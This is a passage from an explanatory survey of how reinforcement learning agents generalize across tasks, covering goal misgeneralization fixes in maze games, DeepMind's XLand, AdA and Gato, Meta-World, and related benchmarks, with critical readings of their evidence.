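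They tested this on three maze games, varying α from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then used versions of PLR and ACCEL, the methods described earlier that favour levels with high estimated regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on any level where the cheese has moved, so these methods should replay such levels more often. In the corner game, they all prevented the failure with α at 1%. ACCEL did best when the researchers supplied the highest achievable score for each level. With those scores, it worked well in all three games at every nonzero α they tested, down to one level in 100,000.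 In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels the designer has made available.

This partly answers the objection, because the designer no longer has to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, or how often to include the levels that would correct it. But it must still be possible to generate those levels. When α was zero, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its random edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The method also needs a correct reward on those unusual levels and good estimates of regret. In the most complex game, which involved keys and chests, ACCEL with a realistic estimate of regret did worse than random sampling.

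Widening a generator may make its levels too hard or too varied to learn from, as happened with the Frogs agents trained at fixed difficulty. For now, widening is a good way to close a gap that the designer already knows about, and regret-based training can make it work with very few examples. Neither method protects against changes in a feature that the designer did not think to vary.

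## DeepMind's XLand agent of 2021

Most of the agents described so far had one goal, such as reaching a coin, and only the levels changed. In XLand, a simulated 3D world, a program generates the goals as well as the maps. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) trained agents on hundreds of thousands of XLand games and tested them on others. It describes the final agent as generally capable across XLand. The results are good evidence that the agent could handle new combinations of familiar conditions on new maps, but there is less evidence that it could handle new kinds of challenge. The study does not show how many training tasks such an agent needs.

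### Worlds, goals and other players

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and a policy for each player other than the agent.

The world is the starting state of the map, including the terrain, the positions of objects and players, and the gadget each player carries. The terrain is a grid of tiles at different heights, with ramps between them. One gadget freezes an object for 5 seconds, and the other removes an object or player for 3 seconds and then returns it to its starting place. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes of game time.

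A goal is a logical formula made of conditions. Each condition says that two things stand in one of four relations: near, on, see or hold. For example, hold(me, purple sphere) is true whenever the player is holding a purple sphere. A goal can also require that a condition be false. Conditions joined by "and" form an option, and a goal is one or more options joined by "or". Here is a goal with two options:

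*A* = hold(me, purple sphere) AND near(me, yellow sphere)

*B* = near(me, yellow sphere) AND see(me, opponent) AND NOT hold(opponent, yellow sphere)

goal = *A* OR *B*

Each requirement counts as 1 if it is met and 0 if not. An option's value is the lowest among its requirements, and the reward is the highest value among the options. Suppose the agent is standing empty-handed next to the yellow sphere and can see the opponent carrying a black cube. Then *A* = min(0, 1) = 0 and *B* = min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. If the opponent drops the cube and picks up the yellow sphere, *B* becomes min(1, 1, 0) = 0 and the reward falls to 0. The agent can restore it by picking up a purple sphere, which makes *A* = 1. The agent can earn 1 point at each time step, so the highest possible score is 900.

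The agent receives images from its own viewpoint, a signal indicating whether it is holding something, and its goal as a table of logical symbols. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to determine from the images whether it has succeeded.

A "game" in XLand is a set of goals, one for each player. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is NOT see(opponent, me). The other players' policies also affect the difficulty. Picking up a sphere is easy if the other player stands still, but much harder if that player runs off with it.

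### A small vocabulary with many combinations

On a grid of 9 by 9 tiles, XLand allows more than 10¹⁶ different terrain layouts in which at least half the area is connected. With up to three options per goal and three conditions per option, it allows more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

These large numbers come from a small set of elements. Objects have three colours and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab), and slabs never appear in goals. Combining the objects, players and coloured floors with the four relations gives 212 conditions. Choosing 3 conditions out of 200, each either required or forbidden, gives about 10 million options. A two-player game can contain six options, so the number of games is roughly 10 million to the sixth power, less the many duplicates.

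An agent can make progress on most of the 10³⁷ possible games without learning a separate skill for each, provided it can recognize each condition, bring it about, and interpret "and", "or" and "not". The difficulty comes from how the conditions interact with the map and the other players. The number of possible games, like the number of seeds in CoinRun, is a poor measure of how varied the required behaviour is.

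The agents also trained on only a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. These made up 3.4 million distinct tasks and took 200 billion time steps, or about 65 episodes per task on average. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second, that is more than six weeks of training. The largest CoinRun training sets had more maps than this, so most of XLand's added breadth is in its goals.

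Random generation alone did not produce enough variety. When Stooke and colleagues sampled games at random, they almost never got a fully competitive one, in which two players can never earn reward at the same time. They therefore used a search procedure that edits the goals until a game has the desired level of competition.

DeepMind's researchers also needed maps that were hard to navigate. They trained a separate agent to find a yellow object and repeatedly made small changes to the maps it trained on. They kept a changed map if this agent succeeded at least once in 100 episodes but in fewer than half of them.

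### Choosing which tasks to train on

Most randomly generated tasks are either too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Before adding a task to the training set, the program runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. The task has to pass three tests:

1. The agent must rarely get a high score. With one possible setting, the program rejects the task if the agent scores more than 450 in any of its ten episodes.
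2. The agent must usually beat random play by some margin, for example by more than 2 points in all ten episodes.
3. Random play must score badly, for example less than 5 points on average.

If a goal requires an object that no player can reach, the agent and random play both score 0, so the task fails the test against random play. If the agent scores between 20 and 100 in every episode and random play scores 0, the task passes, because the agent can already earn some reward and still has plenty of room to improve.

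The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so the researchers adjusted them with population-based training. They trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Every 100 million steps, the program compared the agents on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent was clearly better than another, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changed some of the copied settings. The agents never trained on the validation tasks, but these tasks influenced which agents were kept. The final test used different games and worlds.

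### Five generations of agents

Even with the filter, agents that started from scratch had trouble finding rewards. An agent cannot see its reward, so it risks losing points it may already be earning when it moves an object.

The first two generations therefore trained with a reward called self reward-play. The agent earns a point for making its goal true, then another for making it false again, and so on. This encourages the agent to change things in the world but does not teach it to keep the goal satisfied. The last three generations trained with the ordinary reward.

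Each new generation also learned from the previous one through distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. For the first 4 billion steps, training pushed the new agent's action probabilities towards those of the best earlier agent, but only when the new agent was not already earning reward. The older agent therefore mainly helped the new one find reward. The best agent of each generation also became an opponent or partner for later agents.

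DeepMind designed the agent's network for XLand's goals. The best possible score for a goal with several options is at least as high as that for any single option, because a player can pursue that option alone. The network estimates a value for the whole goal and for each option, and the agent can switch to an option that has a higher estimated value. In one episode, the agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and it did that instead.

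### What the scores measure

The test set combined 1,678 pairs of games and worlds with seven co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. One co-player did nothing, one acted at random, and the others were agents trained on simpler tasks.

Average scores would be hard to interpret, because a good score in one game might be 800 and in another 20. Nobody knows the best possible score for most games either. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the agent's score in each game by the best score that a mixture of reference agents can achieve:

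normalised score = agent's score / best reference score

Both scores are averages over many worlds, against the co-players that are hardest for the player being scored. The researchers then report percentiles of the results. A 10th percentile of 82%, for example, means that the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in about nine out of ten games. An agent that excels at a few games and fails at the rest will therefore do badly on this measure, even if its average is high.

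| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

(The figures in DeepMind's announcement are slightly lower, at 94% of tasks with any reward and a median of 110%.)

A median normalised score of 112% means that the final agent typically beat the reference agents, but it does not show how close the agent came to perfect play. If the reference agents score 200 in a game where a perfect player would score 800, an agent that scores 224 gets a normalised score of 112% but earns only 28% of the points available.

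The share of tasks with any reward is easier to understand, but a task counts even if the agent is rewarded in only one of its 900 time steps, which may happen by accident. Random play also earns reward in some tasks, so the task filter has to check for it.

Stooke and colleagues examined the test tasks in which the agent never scored and judged all of them impossible even for a person. Some required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In another, a physics error had put the object out of reach. They concluded that the agent earned some reward in every test task a person could solve. This conclusion relies on their judgement of the failed tasks, since the paper reports no scores from human players.

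The excluded tasks also involve a skill the agent lacked. Getting another player to stand on a certain floor may be impossible if that player ignores the agent, but it is possible if the player follows the agent around. The researchers built a task of this kind by hand, and the agent failed it too.

### Removing the task filter

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Stooke and colleagues removed some of them and trained each agent for 20 billion steps in a setup similar to the third generation's. Without population-based training, the best agent's 10th percentile score fell by about 20%. Replacing the specialized network as well reduced it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter reduced it by about 65%.

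The filter and self reward-play were both important in the first generation. Agents trained with both earned some reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained with neither learned nothing useful.

The agents without the filter had access to just as much variety, because they drew their tasks from the same generator, but they had no way to concentrate on tasks they could learn from. The Frogs agents of Justesen and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained only on the hardest levels. A broad range of tasks was therefore not enough in XLand without a curriculum. The experiment does not show that a good curriculum would work just as well with far fewer tasks.

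### Experimenting and building ramps

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Some involve situations that the training generator could not produce. The final agent earned some reward in 36 of the 42 tasks. Its average score across all of them was 585, and since no score can exceed 900, that is at least 65% of the best possible average. Not all of the tasks are hard, and one rewards the agent for staying where it starts.

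In another test, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is to line them up with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together, then kept rearranging them. After about 50 seconds, it found a correct arrangement and stopped. The result counts as zero-shot, but a two-minute episode leaves time for a lot of trial and error.

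To stop at the right moment, the agent must recognize success without seeing its reward. The researchers could tell with at least 80% accuracy, from the network's internal activity, whether the agent was in a rewarding state. The network had also been trained to predict which conditions in its goal were true, which makes this result less surprising.

The agent could also adapt when its goal changed. In 500 tasks with a single condition, the researchers replaced the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when its memory was reset and it started with the new goal. This is good evidence that it was following the goal it received rather than settling on one behaviour at the start of the episode. The test was otherwise fairly easy, since the other players did nothing.

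In one episode, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor, but the map had no ramp, whereas training maps always had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place, and walked up it. It could have been looking for a hidden ramp or following a habit of moving things around when it was stuck.

It is unclear how reliably the agent can do this. The paper lists a hand-made task in which the agent must use objects to reach a higher floor, and marks it as never solved. The successful episode may come from a different task, or the agent may succeed only occasionally. DeepMind shows its agents reaching the pyramid in several ways, but cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently.

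### What the agent could not do

The final agent never scored in six of the hand-made tasks. Three of these require it to influence where another player goes, and the other three require it to reach something it cannot simply walk to.

In one task, another player always tries to stay close to the agent. The agent only has to walk to the target floor and let the other player follow. But it cannot see the other player's goal, so it would have to discover that goal by moving around and watching what happens. The agent experimented with cubes but did not experiment with other players in this way.

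The agent was supposed to build a bridge across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. The training maps contained no places where a player could get trapped, so the agent had no reason to learn to avoid them. It did earn some reward in a version with a narrower gap. The agent also failed on maps where it had to build several ramps to climb several floors.

The XLand agent failed with chasms much as the CoinRun agent failed when the coin moved. In both cases, something that never varied in training became important in the test. Training on 700,000 games did not help with chasms, because none of those games took place on a map with a trap.

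### Fine-tuning on hand-made tasks

Stooke and colleagues then trained the final agent further on some of the hand-made tasks, one at a time. Each run lasted 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, and used neither the task filter nor population-based training. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on the same tasks for the same length of time. The table gives average scores as a percentage of 900.

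| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent, fine-tuned on the task | 77% |

No agent can score 900 in most of these tasks, because it needs time to reach the objects. The 77% figure therefore understates how close the fine-tuned agents came to the best possible score. The zero-shot average here is lower than the 65% on all 42 tasks because it covers only the tasks the researchers used for fine-tuning.

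The agents that trained from scratch earned no reward in most tasks, while the XLand agent even learned to lead the other player to the target floor. The comparison shows how much earlier training helps with a new task, but not whether it saves time overall, because the XLand agent had already practised for 200 billion steps, about 2,000 times as long as the fine-tuning.

### How new the test tasks were

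The claim of general capability depends on how different the test tasks were from the training tasks. The main text says that the validation set excluded games and worlds within a certain distance of those in the test set. But the appendix gives a weaker rule for the training tasks. The program rejected a training game only if it matched a validation or test game, including versions with the colours swapped, and rejected a training world only if it matched one in those sets.

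Under this rule, a training game could be very similar to a test game. For example, the agent might train on holding a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid and be tested on holding it near a yellow cube. With more than 10³⁷ possible games, two complicated ones would almost never be identical anyway, so the rule mainly affects simple games.

The agent's own goal did not have to be new either, because a game counts as new if its combination of players' goals is new. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge this for hide and seek. The agent never trained on the full game, but it did train on the seeker's goal of seeing the other player, in games where the other player had some goal other than hiding.

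Two of the seven test co-players do nothing or act at random. They behave the same way whatever their goal is, so changing that goal makes no difference to the agent. The paper does not report how many of the agent's own goals in the test set had also appeared in training. The overlap was probably small for goals with three options and larger for goals with a single condition, since there are only 424 of these if each of the 212 conditions can be required or forbidden.

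A harder test would leave part of the vocabulary out of training. Hill and colleagues did this when they taught an agent the word "not" with some object names and tested it with others. The XLand researchers could, for instance, have trained an agent without ever asking it to put a sphere on a floor and then tested it on that task, but they report no such experiment. Their generated test tasks show that the agent could combine familiar conditions in new ways, which is a real achievement for an agent that acts from images in a 3D world. The evidence for tasks outside the generator's range comes from a few dozen hand-made examples, and the results are mixed.

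### Whether the number of games mattered

DeepMind describes a lack of varied training tasks as one of the main reasons earlier agents did not generalize across games. It built XLand to remove this limitation, but the study does not test the explanation directly, because no experiment in the paper or its appendix varies the number of games or worlds while keeping everything else the same.

The agent's success with 700,000 games therefore does not show how many it needed. Perhaps 7,000 would have been enough with the same filter, or perhaps the agent would have kept improving with 7 million. Comparing the generations does not help, because later agents also had better teachers, more varied co-players and, from the third generation on, a different reward. DeepMind's later agent AdA, covered in the next section, provides more direct evidence on the number of tasks.

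Some online commentators in 2021 went beyond these results, calling the agent a proof of concept for general goal-directed AI, comparable to GPT-1 among language models. They expected a far more capable successor after a few more papers and much more computing power. Others asked about an apparent inconsistency in the results on tool use. Stooke and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their results "hint at" the possibility of training agents with general capabilities across vast task spaces. DeepMind said that the agents were starting to be generally capable "within this task space".

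That qualification matters because all 700,000 games share the same controls, physics and kinds of object, so the tasks vary widely but the domain hardly changes. The agent could not be expected to play an Atari game, where both the images and the actions would be unfamiliar. DeepMind later took a different approach with SIMA 2, which uses the language model Gemini to act in several 3D virtual worlds. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, one of the researchers behind the Mario experiment, calls SIMA 2 an interesting result and says that earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded.

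## Experiments that vary the number and complexity of tasks

Some studies compare agents trained on smaller and larger sets of tasks, though DeepMind's study of its 2021 XLand agent did not vary the number of training tasks. Increasing the number of hand-designed tasks from 10 to 45 has made little difference to performance on new tasks. Larger pools have helped when they contained millions or billions of generated tasks, but the most direct experiment compares only two pool sizes.

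### Training on 10 or 45 robot tasks

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen et al., 2019) introduced 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The agent receives the positions of the gripper and objects as numbers, not images. The positions of objects and goals vary within each task, so the benchmark varies both the task and, to some extent, the level.

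Two versions of the benchmark test meta-reinforcement learning. ML10 has 10 training tasks and ML45 has 45, and each has five held-out test tasks. The agent does not receive the goal's position, so it has to use its early attempts to find out what earns reward.

Yu and colleagues compared three methods. RL² feeds the history of states, actions and rewards into the policy, so the agent can adapt without changing its weights. MAML learns starting weights that need only a little further training to do well on a new task, which makes it closer to fine-tuning. PEARL infers a compact description of the task from experience. The table gives the highest success rates reached, as percentages.

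| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, unseen tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

MAML and PEARL scored 8 or 9 points higher on unseen tasks when trained on 45 tasks instead of 10, while RL² scored slightly lower. These differences are small because each test has only five tasks, each worth 20 points, and the two sets of test tasks may not be equally hard. The gap between RL²'s training and test scores shrank from 51 points to 37, but only because its training score fell.

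McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation, so later papers had compared results that were not comparable. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for success was about 1,200 per step under the old functions and 10 under the new ones. The conference version of *Meta-World* used the old rewards, while the later version, which reports the figures above, used the new ones.

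McLean and colleagues reran MAML and RL² ten times each under both the old and the new rewards. On the unseen tasks, RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input. The differences among the other three combinations of algorithm and rewards were not statistically significant, and they describe the overall performance as modest.

They also added a set of 25 training tasks and compared MAML across the three sizes. It performed about the same with 10, 25 and 45 tasks. The agents still failed on most of the unseen tasks, so even 45 training tasks may be too few.

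McLean and colleagues similarly suggest that current methods cope better when only the positions within a single task vary than when the tasks themselves differ, and they recommend benchmarks that fill in the range between the two. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its agent is nearly perfect on six tasks when only hidden details of the task vary. On ML45, it matches an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent on the training tasks, and it can adapt to a new goal in all 50 environments, though that goal is simply to reach a point.

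### When training tasks interfere with each other

Adding tasks can also make an agent worse at the tasks it trains on. McLean and colleagues tested several agents that receive a label for the current task and are scored only on their training tasks. With the new reward functions, one agent, Soft Modularization, succeeded 84.9% of the time with 10 tasks and 65.8% with 50. They also compared a simpler agent on 10, 25 and 50 tasks, and attributed its decline to the network's limited capacity. Training in these runs took about 6 hours for 10 tasks, 12 for 25 and 25 for 50.

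*AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that tasks with different reward scales produce unbalanced training errors, which makes it hard to extend meta-reinforcement learning beyond small variations of one task.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) found the opposite. It trained agents to control a simulated humanoid robot on 1, 4 or 9 tasks at a time, such as walking, running and crawling. With the same total number of steps, the average score on eight of these tasks rose with each increase in the number of tasks. Walking and running pushed the network's weights in more similar directions than walking and crawling did, so related tasks probably helped each other. Scores had not levelled off at nine tasks. However, this experiment, too, tested agents on tasks they had practised, so it shows that learning several tasks together can be efficient but doesn't show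 whether the agents could do a new task.

### AdA and rules that change the world

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), trained on far more tasks than its predecessor. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) describes the agent and its environment, XLand 2.0, which adds *production rules* to the original XLand. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects named in the condition vanish and the new objects listed in the rule appear.

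The generator links one to four rules into a chain that leads to the goal, then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules. For example, the goal might be to hold a purple cube in a world that contains none. One rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come within a metre of each other. A dead-end rule might turn the black cube into something useless if it touches a pyramid, making the task impossible until the world resets.

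The generator can also hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. The agent may see only that a rule exists, or it may see which objects the rule involves but not whether they have to touch. The generator can also mask one kind of object wherever it appears in the rules.

Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. During training, AdA gets between one and six trials in a row. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA receives its reward from the previous step, so it can tell when something has worked.

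One of the hand-made test tasks shows why a single attempt may not be enough to measure a player's ability. Only one of three spheres creates the object the player needs when picked up, and the player has time to reach just one sphere per trial. On the first trial, even a perfect player can only guess and will be right a third of the time, so a zero-shot score would be a poor measure of ability. A player who remembers the earlier trials can succeed two thirds of the time on the second trial and every time on the third.

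The goals are simpler than in the first XLand. Each is a single condition or its negation, and most of the added variety is in how the world behaves. With four shapes, three colours and at most five rules, the system can produce at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. This number, like the first XLand's 10³⁷ games, comes from combining a small set of elements. Bauer and colleagues sampled pools of tasks before training, the largest containing 25 billion tasks.

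### Memory and training

AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. At each step it can refer back to a stored record of about 1,800 steps by default, enough for six of the longest trials. When the researchers replaced the transformer with an ordinary recurrent network of the same total size, the agent could not adapt. Giving the recurrent network a mechanism for looking up past events restored most of the lost performance. An agent therefore gains little from a broad set of tasks with repeated trials if it cannot use what it learned in earlier trials.

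Selecting training tasks with a filter like the one used for the 2021 agent, or with a modified form of Prioritized Level Replay, also worked much better than sampling tasks at random. As in 2021, new agents began by imitating an earlier one. Without this teacher, a large network did worse than a much smaller one.

Bauer and colleagues trained the main single-player agent for 100 billion steps and tested it on 1,000 generated tasks whose maps and games were not in the training set. They scored it by dividing its reward on the last trial by the best reward of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. More trials raised the score on over 80% of the tasks. Learning to adapt did not reduce the agent's zero-shot performance, since its first-trial scores were no worse than those of an agent trained only for single trials.

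### The comparison with human players

A hundred people also played 30 hand-made tasks, after practising on 23 others to learn the controls and how rules work. Because people can't erase their memory of a task, each person played each task only once, with a set number of trials between one and eight. About 19 people played each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans' did, especially over the first few trials. In a task where one hidden rule creates the required cube and another destroys the ingredients, AdA tried different combinations, found the right one, and carried it out more efficiently in later trials. With eight trials, it did almost as well as the fine-tuned agent.

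This is good evidence that AdA adapts about as quickly as people within XLand. It is weaker evidence about whether AdA or people play better, since the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA never trained on the hand-made tasks, but the researchers used scores on them to choose the settings for their best agent, so the tasks weren't entirely independent of AdA's development.

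AdA failed on some tasks that people could solve. In one, the player must bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Using an object as a tool in this way is extremely rare in XLand, and the pool of billions of tasks had hardly any examples of it. Watching a successful human demonstration from the player's own viewpoint helped AdA in some simpler tasks, but it still could not do this one. Even an agent fine-tuned on the task failed.

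### Increasing the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion

Bauer and colleagues also measured the effect of the task pool's size directly, by training agents on two pools. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. On each pool, they trained one network with 23 million transformer parameters and one with 75 million. All four agents trained for 25 billion steps with the same filter and teacher, so agents with the same network size used about the same amount of computation.

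Agents trained on the larger pool did better on the test tasks at both the median and the 20th percentile. The improvement was especially clear at the 20th percentile, so the larger pool helped most on the tasks where the agents were weakest. The larger network also gained more than the smaller one, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially likely to overfit to a small pool. They present the gains only in graphs, without exact figures.

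The agents trained on far fewer tasks than even the 200 million in the smaller pool. Under the filter's standard settings, an agent plays each accepted task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps. In 25 billion steps, it could train on at most about 11 million tasks, and probably far fewer because most episodes are longer. Agents would therefore rarely have returned to the same task with either pool. The main difference was that each world and game came up roughly a tenth as often in the larger pool.

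The experiment increased the number of worlds and the number of games together, so it can't show whether new maps or new rules mattered more. Two pool sizes are also too few to show whether the benefit levels off. Each result comes from a single training run, although the median score varied little across five repeated runs of a similar agent, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04. The researchers report that the differences in their comparisons were well above one standard deviation.

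### Making the tasks simpler

Another experiment varied the complexity of the tasks while keeping their number about the same. One set of agents trained on the 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The other agents trained with the same kinds of goals, rules and objects, but always in one empty room. To make up for the missing worlds, the researchers used 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, which made this pool slightly larger, at 250 million tasks.

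In the empty room, scores fell when the network grew beyond 42 million transformer parameters. With many worlds, scores kept rising up to at least 75 million parameters. Simple tasks therefore seem to limit how much an agent gains from a larger network, even when there are hundreds of millions of such tasks. In CoinRun, having too few levels had similarly limited the larger network.

This comparison has a significant flaw. The two sets of agents trained for the same number of steps but had different teachers, and the teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six earlier agents. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the tasks. Each set of agents was also tested on its own kind of task, so the experiment does not show whether training in complex worlds would help an agent in an empty room.

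The benefit of a larger network also depends on whether agents are compared after the same number of training steps or the same amount of total computation. When the researchers held computation equal, a network with about 57 million transformer parameters did best, because larger networks completed far fewer training steps.

### XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix

AdA and its teacher took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialized processors, so repeating such experiments is expensive. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) puts XLand's goals and production rules into a flat grid world that runs at millions of steps per second. According to *XLand-100B* (2024), earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning had mostly used very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones, because training on many varied tasks required so much computation.

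XLand-MiniGrid has four standard sets of a million unique tasks each, named trivial, small, medium and high, which differ in how diverse their tasks are. Comparing agents trained on each set would measure the effect of diversity with the number of tasks held constant, much as the empty-room experiment tried to do. Testing whether the benefit of more tasks levels off would require training on samples of different sizes from one set. *XLand-100B* provides recordings of agents learning nearly 30,000 of these tasks. Existing methods trained on the recordings struggled with new tasks, but they were trained on only one size of dataset, so the result doesn't show whether more tasks would have helped.

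*Kinetix* (2024) generates 2D physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one (*DeepPHY*, 2025), so in the terms used for CoinRun, the puzzles are many levels of one task. But the agent may control a walking robot in one level and a pinball machine in another, and levels that require such different skills are hard to distinguish from separate tasks.

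The generator rejects levels that are solved when the agent does nothing. The benchmark also includes 74 hand-made levels, such as a catapult and a lorry. These allow a harder test than new random levels would, as hand-made levels did in Frogs, but they don't measure how many generated levels an agent needs to train on.

### Meta-training in randomized worlds

Within each of XLand, XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix, tasks share a lot of structure, such as the way objects move. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) removed most of it in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces abstract worlds made up of numbered states. In each world, it randomizes where every action leads and which moves earn reward. The worlds have no images, objects or physics that the agent could recognize from one to the next.

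Purely random worlds tend to be too easy, so AnyMDP ranks the states and limits how far an action can move the agent along the ranking. The most valuable states are at the far end, and the chance of reaching them by acting randomly falls exponentially with distance, so an agent has to learn the way there in stages.

The agent, OmniRL, learns by imitation. Because the researchers know each world's full rules, they can calculate the best action in every state and train the network to predict it from the history so far. The histories come from several kinds of agent, including poor ones, so the network also learns what to do after mistakes. Training used 6 billion steps in total, in histories of up to 512,000 steps each.

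In this setting, the agent needed at least 10,000 different training tasks before it could learn new ones. With too few, it learned to recognize which training task it was facing and recall what to do. Bertran and colleagues' agents similarly recognized their CoinRun levels, but this agent used several attempts to identify the task.

Agents began to learn new tasks at 10,000 training tasks, but this was not the point at which additional tasks stopped helping. Like the level counts, this number depends on the generator and the method. Wang and colleagues argue that in more conventional generated games, such as mazes, the benefit shrinks after a few hundred variants because the underlying rules stay the same. That seems too pessimistic as a general claim, since scores on unseen levels in CoinRun-Platforms kept rising up to hundreds of thousands of training levels. However, those agents were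 tested zero-shot and did not have to learn new rules.

OmniRL's abstract worlds also leave out much of what makes other tasks difficult. *ICR-RL* (2025) notes that OmniRL works only in environments with discrete states and actions and needs a huge amount of specialized training. *ICR-RL* avoids that training by using a general-purpose prediction model that was not trained on any reinforcement learning tasks.

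Wang and colleagues also found that broader generalization may require a longer period of adaptation. An agent that expects one of a few familiar tasks can identify it after a few steps, whereas one that assumes very little has to discover most of the rules. They recommend judging such agents mainly by their eventual performance rather than their performance after a few attempts. AdA adapted within a few short trials, but it had already learned how objects, movement and production rules worked in XLand and only had to find out which rules applied.

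## Generalist agents trained on recorded play from many domains

Each of the agents described so far worked in a single domain. Even the billions of tasks available to AdA shared the same controls and kinds of object. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato, a single network, learned to play Atari games, control simulated robots and stack real blocks by imitating recordings of specialist agents.

Gato is good evidence that one network can do hundreds of tasks it was trained on. There is less evidence that training on many domains helps with new tasks. Pretraining often made a new task easier to learn, but data from the same domain alone usually produced most of the benefit, and the results on Atari conflict.

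### How Gato turns play into a sequence

A joystick and a robot arm produce different kinds of data. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, dealt with this by converting everything into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes:

- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
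- Joint readings and motor commands are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, sorted into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small convolutional network turns each patch into a list of numbers that the main network can use.

For example, a motor command of 0.5 is three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. At each time step, the sequence contains the observation, a separator, and the action, in that order.

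Gato itself is a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters. It learns to predict tokens from the ones before them, by minimizing

*L*(θ) = − Σ<sub>b</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> *m*(b, l) · log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>l</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>l−1</sub>)

Here *b* counts the sequences in a training batch, *l* counts the tokens in a sequence, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the network gives to the actual next token. The factor *m* is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato doesn't learn to predict its observations. If the specialist pressed "left", the loss for that token is about 0.1 when Gato gave "left" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when Gato gave it a probability of 0.1.

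Gato learned by imitation, also called behavioural cloning, with no trial and error of its own. The specialists it imitated had already explored the tasks, mostly by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues trained Gato only on episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

Two tasks in the same domain can look identical on the screen, so Gato needs to be shown which one to do. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task. In tests, Gato by default received part of a successful demonstration before it started. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the criticism that this approach requires a demonstration from a policy that already performs well.

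### What the 604 tasks contain

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images. A table in their paper groups the control tasks by domain and gives each group's share of the training data.

| Domain | Tasks | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (first-person 3D mazes and rooms) | 254 | 9% |
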